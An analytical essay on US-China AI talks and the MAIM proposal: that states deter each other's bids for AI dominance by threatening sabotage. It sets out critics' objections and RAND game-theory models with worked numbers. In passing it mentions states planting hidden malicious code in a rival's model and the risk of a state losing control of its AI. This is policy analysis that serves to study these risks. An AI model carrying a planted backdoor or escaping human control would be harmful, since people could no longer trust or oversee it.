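The two governments have developed the arrangement only slightly. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were to be settled in the coming days. By 21 November there was no public sign that either government had used the channel.

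The meeting produced one new commitment, at least in the American account. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese statement quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that AI should remain under human control. Such a rule might prevent an AI from starting a war by itself, but it would not stop a president from ordering an attack on a rival's AI project, which is how the sabotage in *AI 2027* begins.

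Relations are still better than in the scenario, where China's approaches to American diplomats fail. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by November and expected to meet again in December. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for the two to cooperate. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that belief also gives China less reason to attack.

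## The argument that mutual threats of sabotage deter a race

If a government would rather attack than lose the AI race for good, the threat of attack might deter its rival from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, bases a policy on this possibility. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rivals would disable the AI project of a state that sought AI dominance, rather than destroy its cities.

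### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state can see that a rival is making a bid for AI dominance before the bid succeeds.
2. It can disable the rival's project, by means that start with spying and hacking and go up to missile strikes on data centres.
3. A rival with sole control of superintelligence would be so dangerous that disabling the project is worth the risk of war.
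4. The rival believes that the attack would come.
5. Therefore no state makes the bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the reasons in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers would need little justification, since their job already includes watching a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it.

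Other parts of this deterrent don't exist yet. States would have to tell each other which projects they would sabotage, and agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts small and gives the other side a chance to back down. They would need inspections or other ways to check what data centres are doing. They would also have to avoid protecting their own projects too well, because the threat of sabotage only works if rivals can carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal version works without treaties. They hope it would hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

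Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) distinguishes the claim that states will behave like this from the claim that they should. Someone could expect China to sabotage an American project and still think it reckless to encourage such sabotage.

### Seeing the bid

A red line is a threshold that triggers a response when a rival crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no human help. They agree with their critics that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold to influence anyone.

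Deterrence is difficult because a company can approach full automation gradually, which Wildeford and Delaney call the salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's progress multiplier climbs from 3 to about 50 between January and September 2027, and no single step looks like an act of war. On a strict reading of full automation, OpenBrain reaches it only with Agent-4 in September, a month after China loses its last spy inside the company.

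Progress in software is also hard to see from outside. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better training method. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and that a model can improve a good deal after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this through spies. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress reliably.

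Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on detecting a violation and a state can't detect one without the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but that would be closer to ordinary blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to notice and respond. They add that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly which drones or jets a NATO country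 would shoot down, but probably sends fewer than it otherwise would.

These examples address the objection that the line is vague, but not the objection that nobody can see who has crossed it. Governments can see a blackout or a jet over Poland, and only have to decide how seriously to take it. If OpenBrain automated its research in secret, China might not know it had happened.

### Disabling the project

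Critics mostly accept that sabotage would slow a rival, but doubt that it would stop one. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Malicious software that destroys hardware has to reach many kinds of machine with different owners, who can unplug them once they notice the attack. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Abecassis had watched tabletop exercises in which both countries covertly sabotaged each other, and had yet to see hacking or even missile strikes halt AI development in one.

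In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That seems too strict a test, since an attacker might need to destroy only a few of the largest sites. But the defender could spread out its chips or bury them. Wildeford and Delaney expect that advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across many places, could make AI projects much harder to find and disable.

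Repeating the sabotage helps less than it might seem. If a project needs $T$ months of undisturbed work and constant sabotage removes a share $s$ of its speed, it takes

$$\frac{T}{1-s}$$

months. At the 3% slowdown that Dean forecasts for the spring of 2027, a 12-month project takes 12.4 months. At his peak of 40% it takes 20, and only at about 90% does it take ten years. Strikes might cost a rival anything from a few months to a few years. All of these are delays, and a delay prevents a bid only if the attacker can keep renewing it while the victim gets better at defending itself.

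Sabotage might do harm in a way these calculations leave out. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have. The project would finish on time, but the Pentagon might not dare to use the model. He also mentions a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could ruin enough electronics and power equipment to set American AI back by years, though few governments would regard such an attack as a limited response.

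Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening a project against sabotage takes money and time away from research, so the threat slows the rival even if nobody acts on it. The same happens in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent's precautions against hackers hinder its work. But in Dean's forecast both projects still have level 5 security for their weights by December 2027, which would make sabotage hardest just as superintelligence gets close. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work has a reason to advise against level 5. Companies could stop at level 4 and still keep out criminals and most states, but the rival they fear most could get in, to steal as well as to sabotage.

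### Running the risk

Hendrycks and Khoja, like Katzke and Futerman, argue that China would risk a war to stop a US bid for superintelligence because it would fear a rival that could defeat even a nuclear-armed country. They add that no promise of good behaviour would reassure the loser of the race, and that other states would be in danger even if the winner meant well, because it might lose control of its AI. On this view, a country that sabotages such a bid is defending itself against aggression.

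Mazarr doubts that such a moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to turn into weapons and wealth. On this view, a country only slightly behind at each step would never have to choose between war and submission. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AIs do all the research. Deterrence theory can't settle this disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which recurs throughout the subject.

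Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, China would still have to fear the American response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Delaney adds that a dominant United States might not bother to overthrow the Chinese government, because doing so would still take resources and would interrupt trade.

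Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on his own uncertainty. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If it does, he gives 60% to Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those happen, he gives 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Together,

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

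He describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, though, the attacks have already caused that delay before the United States decides whether to back down. The chance of the delay is therefore 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. Neither figure includes the chance that the threat alone prevents a race, which is what MAIM is meant to do. Lowering all three of his guesses by ten percentage points would reduce the 25% to 15%, and raising them by ten points would increase it to 39%.

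### Believing the threat, and stopping

A threat of sabotage deters only if it remains credible despite the other side's counter-threat. The United States could commit itself to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hide their progress and protect them better. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. American leaders might also suspect a bluff, since China has often issued "final" warnings and then done nothing. States now consider training an AI model ordinary, and bombing a data centre to stop it would be far outside what they consider normal.

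Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that an escalation ladder lets a state prove it is serious by taking small actions first.

Even a threat that the rival believes may not stop it. A RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objects that a state which halts its AI programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme gets sabotaged. It may as well try. Suppose that success would be worth $G$, that a failed attempt costs $K$, and that $q$ is the chance of succeeding despite sabotage. Compared with giving up, the attempt pays if

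$$q > \frac{K}{G+K}$$

If the prize is worth 99 times what the project costs, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify the attempt, so sabotage would have to work more than 99 times in 100 to deter it. The required chance of success rises quickly as $K$ increases. If the loss from failure would equal the gain from success, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%.

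This arithmetic helps explain Abecassis's main worry. MAIM starts out as deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail. If sabotage can only delay the project, the attacker has to turn to deterrence by punishment, which persuades the rival that it will suffer even if it succeeds. The attacker then has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and punishment of that kind escalates more easily. He acknowledges that leaders often dislike gambles, so a cautious government might give up a project that would probably fail, even if trying were a slightly better bet.

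Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences, but argue that MAIM would be useful even if one did. Threats tied to full automation would push it towards less dangerous methods, and if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that states might still make the bid, though more slowly and with more warning.

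### Why MAIM is not MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence work and find most of it missing here:

| | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A launch | Gradual progress with no agreed threshold |
| Visibility | Good, in time to react | Projects may be hidden, and their power is hard to judge |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually clear | Hard if AI carries out the attack |
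| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| Risk of losing control | Small, as warheads don't launch themselves | Serious |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider most of this irrelevant because MAIM relies on preemption, whereas MAD relies on retaliation after an attack. They compare this preemption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It requires neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who attacked, since a company that expects sabotage may hesitate even if it could not identify the saboteur.

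They seem right about the threat itself, but their escalation ladder has a problem. It relies on small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and the rival will miss the warning if it takes the fault for bad luck or blames the wrong country. A covert attack meant as a warning therefore has to be traceable, which removes much of the safety of acting covertly.

Mazarr makes the more basic objection that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, as the other would always have enough weapons left to hit back. MAIM instead keeps both sides exposed and makes striking first the official policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories in near panic. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also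 be able to prevent the attack, so both would be in a hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja think that these dangers come from the race itself and that a secretive race between well-protected projects would be worse.

The critics propose opposing remedies. Abecassis wants red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see both activities, but drawing the line there would mean giving up many benefits of advanced AI for a time. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, keep roughly level, and disperse and protect their projects so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Under MAIM,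 states would be asked to limit the protection that these RAND authors recommend.

### A model of the choice to accelerate

Two formal models from RAND help show where the disagreement lies. The earlier one, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), does not include sabotage. Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI first and receives $A$, while the other receives a smaller amount, $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by $c$ because of the added risk of catastrophe.

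One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| Accelerated | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

To solve it, take made-up values of $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.25$, and try a low and a high cost of catastrophe:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if $c = 10$ | Payoff if $c = 30$ |
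|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With the low cost, the two countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 70 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival also accelerates. Each country therefore accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by both being cautious.

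At the high cost, accelerating against a cautious rival brings only 50, so a country that trusts its rival is happy to stay cautious. But if the rival accelerates, the catastrophe risk is there anyway, and it's better to get 30 than 10. Both outcomes are now stable. The switch comes where $c$ equals the gain from getting ahead of a cautious rival,

$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

which is 20 here.

If a country thinks its rival will stay cautious with probability $t$, caution is the better choice when $t > g/c$. When the cost $c$ is 30, $t$ must be above two-thirds, and when $c$ is 10, no amount of trust is enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for the countries to share information about the risks and verify each other's restraint.

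The paper also lists assumptions that could change the result. The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a second reckless country adds nothing to the danger of catastrophe created by the first. If each reckless country added its own cost of 30, two reckless countries would each get 0, while a cautious country facing a reckless rival would still get 10. Caution would then be best whatever the rival did, so the countries wouldn't need to trust each other.

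### Playing more than once

Abraham, Kavner and Moon then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. With probability $p$ it doesn't arrive in a given round, and both collect some ordinary profit from their AI. Each country gets $C$ if both were cautious and $D$ if both accelerated, and a country that accelerated alone gets $F$. Suppose that they agree to be cautious, and that after a single violation both accelerate for ever. The agreement holds if

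$$c + \frac{p}{1-p}(C-D) > (1-p)g + p(F-D)$$

The left side is what a cheat loses later, and the right side is what it gains at once. Take the low catastrophe cost of 10, with $C = 5$, $D = 3$ and $F = 6$:

| Chance that AGI arrives this round | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 50% | 12 | 11.5 | Barely |
| 75% | 10.7 | 15.75 | No |

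With these numbers, countries that could not cooperate in a single round can cooperate over repeated rounds while AGI is probably some way off. Cooperation breaks down when AGI is close, because there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. Cooperation also requires each country to notice if the other cheats. If each fixed its pace at the start and could not react, cooperation would fail at every value of $p$ here, since a country that accelerates alone also does better in the meantime.

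### A model of the choice to sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root of RAND, the countries can sabotage each other. The order of the payoffs is what makes its first round a Prisoner's Dilemma, so small illustrative numbers will do. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
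| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. China faces the same choices and payoffs. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

Root finds that each of his later additions (wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes) makes the rivalry more unstable. It may seem odd that repetition should hurt, when it can rescue cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The same small numbers show how the other two additions could undo its benefits. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, and that one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good. Averaged over the expected rounds, an attacker gets

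$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.2$$

which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so peace holds. If a breakthrough weapon raised the reward for a surprise attack from 4 to 20, the average would be 3.8 and peace would fail. A strike that might leave the victim unable to retaliate has a similar effect. If it succeeded with probability $d$, and the attacker then went on collecting 4 in every round, the average would be $2.2 + 1.8d$. Attacking would pay once $d$ was above 44%.

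Only the shared dangers that Root adds last, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, might make cooperation possible. If the added danger from any sabotage lowered both sides' payoffs by 2, attacking a cooperative rival would bring 2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Neither side would want to start, so shared danger could preserve an existing peace. It wouldn't create one in this example, because once one side had started, the other would still do better by joining in, with 0 instead of –1.

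### Why the threat works in one account and not in the other

MAIM and Root's first round both involve two frightened countries that are able to sabotage each other. In MAIM the threat is enough, while in Root's game both carry it out. An obvious difference is timing. Root's players move at the same time, so neither can make its sabotage depend on what the other does, and a threat that doesn't depend on the rival's behaviour can't change it. But timing isn't the whole difference, as a slightly richer example shows. A leading country either holds back or makes a bid for dominance, and its rival watches and then decides whether to attack:

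| Leader | Rival | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff in MAIM | Rival's payoff if sabotage always pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Leaves it alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back | Sabotages | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Makes a bid | Leaves it alone | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a bid | Sabotages | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the MAIM column, the rival sabotages a bid, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0, and leaves a restrained leader alone, because 3 is better than 2. The leader can predict this, so it knows it will get 2 if it makes the bid and 3 if it doesn't. It therefore holds back, and nobody attacks.

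The only change in the last column is that the rival gets 4 for sabotaging a restrained leader, as a country does for attacking a cooperative one in Root's game. The rival therefore sabotages the leader whether it holds back or makes the bid. The leader gets 1 if it holds back and 2 if it makes the bid, so it makes the bid.

Which of the two accounts is right therefore depends on whether we assume that a country gains by sabotaging a rival that is holding back. The MAIM proposal is mostly about making the threat of sabotage frightening, but deterrence also requires a promise not to sabotage a rival that holds back. If the country in the lead doesn't believe that promise, a more frightening threat only gives it more reason to hurry.

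The rival must also be able to tell restraint from a bid. Suppose it acts on intelligence that is right with probability $a$. In the MAIM case, holding back is then worth $3a + 1(1-a)$ to the leader on average, and a bid is worth $2a + 5(1-a)$. Holding back is better only if $a$ is above 80%. Below that, the rival mistakenly attacks leaders that held back, and fails to attack leaders that made a bid, often enough to make a bid the better choice. This is true even though the rival would never knowingly attack a leader that held back.

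The answer probably depends on the kind of sabotage. A missile strike on a restrained rival would risk a war for little gain, so strikes fit the MAIM column. Quiet hacking is cheap and hard to trace, and a government might use it to slow its rival by 2% or 3% whether or not the rival had done anything alarming, as both sides did in the exercises that Abecassis watched. This is a problem for the escalation ladder, which begins with covert sabotage. If both countries already hack each other routinely, neither will recognize another corrupted training run as a warning that it has crossed a line.
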